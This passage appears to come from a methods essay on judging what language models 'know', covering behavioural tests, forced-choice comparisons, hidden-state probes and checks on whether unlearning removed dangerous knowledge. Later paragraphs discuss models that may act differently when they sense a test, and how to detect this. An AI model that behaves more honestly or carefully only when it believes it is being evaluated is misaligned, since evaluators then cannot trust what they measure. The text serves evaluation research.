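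A stricter definition requires the model to use the category in its behaviour. This excludes information that doesn't affect what the model does, and it allows babies and animals to know things they can't say. It would also give Llama some credit in the digit study, where it was more confident about which number was larger when the two differed in length.

A model's behaviour can match a category without depending on it. A coin-sorting machine puts every coin in the right tube by measuring its diameter, but it has no information about what the coins are worth. Llama may similarly respond to some property that is correlated with length. Researchers can test this by separating the two properties, just as one could test the machine with a blank metal disc the size of a coin. But they first have to think of the right alternative property.

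The strictest definition of knowledge requires that the model can report the category. The best argument for it is that a reported category has uses that an unreported one lacks, because users can check it and the model can combine it with other information. The Jacobian lens experiments suggest that reporting and flexible reasoning rely on some of the same representations. Calderon and colleagues use a demanding version, in which a model has to answer correctly when a question is asked in several wordings and in both directions.

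But in their own results, a model could pick the answer to a reverse question from a list even when it couldn't produce that answer itself, so whether it counts as knowing the fact depends on the test. Judging knowledge by answers would also mean that the giant lookup table in Block's thought experiment knows everything it contains, which many people would reject.

Evaluators rarely have to settle which definition of "knows" is right. To check that training has removed dangerous information, they mainly need to know whether the information can still be decoded from the model's internal representations, because another prompt or further training might bring it out. Whether the model uses the information matters more for predicting what it will do, and whether it can report the information matters more for deciding whether to rely on its explanations. Saying which of these a study found is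 usually clearer than saying that the model "knows".

### Judging a model by its outputs alone

Before concluding from wrong answers that a model lacks the information, an evaluator should make the task easier by restoring the context in which the model probably learned the fact, offering the answer among plausible alternatives, adding examples, and letting the model reason first. If the model still fails every time but succeeds on similar items, missing information is the most likely explanation.

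If a model gives the same answer to every question, an evaluator can learn almost nothing from its accuracy about what it can distinguish. If the developer provides log-probabilities, the evaluator can use them to recalibrate the answers. If only text is available, including examples of both answers in the prompt may make the model less likely to give the same answer every time.

Comparisons can reveal a grouping that the model doesn't name. The 17 numbers in the digit study would suit the forced-choice method, since each number could be a cue with the other 16 as options. If a model chose 8 and 7 as the numbers most related to 9, and 11 and 12 as those most related to 10, the boundary between 9 and 10 would be affecting its answers. The evaluator would need to vary the order of the options and include a cue such as 15 as a control.

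A right answer is better evidence about a model's internal structure when the obvious shortcuts would lead to a wrong answer, as with the conclusions that use the same words in different roles. Even then, it is evidence of what the model can do, not of how its hidden states are arranged.

An evaluator also shouldn't assume that a model treats tests like ordinary use just because it doesn't mention being tested. The evaluator can learn more by giving the model the same task twice, once in the style of a test and once as a user might ask it, and comparing its behaviour. A difference matters whether or not the model mentions a test.

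### Adding evidence from hidden states

An evaluator who can read hidden states should still start with the outputs. If the logits already distinguish the categories, a probe may add little, so the important figure is the probe's improvement over the logits on the same items.

The next step is to test whether the probe's success depends much on this particular model. A fair comparison needs text-only classifiers, and the evaluator can also train the same kind of probe on another model's hidden states. If the second probe does equally well, many models may be able to infer the category from the input, and the result is weak evidence that the first model has special information about its own answers.

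To establish that a model's unstated distinction between tests and ordinary use matters, researchers should show that changing the hidden states along the probe's direction affects how honestly or carefully the model acts, not just how often it mentions tests.

A probe's failure to find information is only weak evidence that the model lacks it, which matters most when a developer claims to have removed dangerous knowledge. An evaluator checking such a claim should probe several layers and tokens, use facts the model never knew as a baseline, and test whether a little further training on related material brings the answers back.
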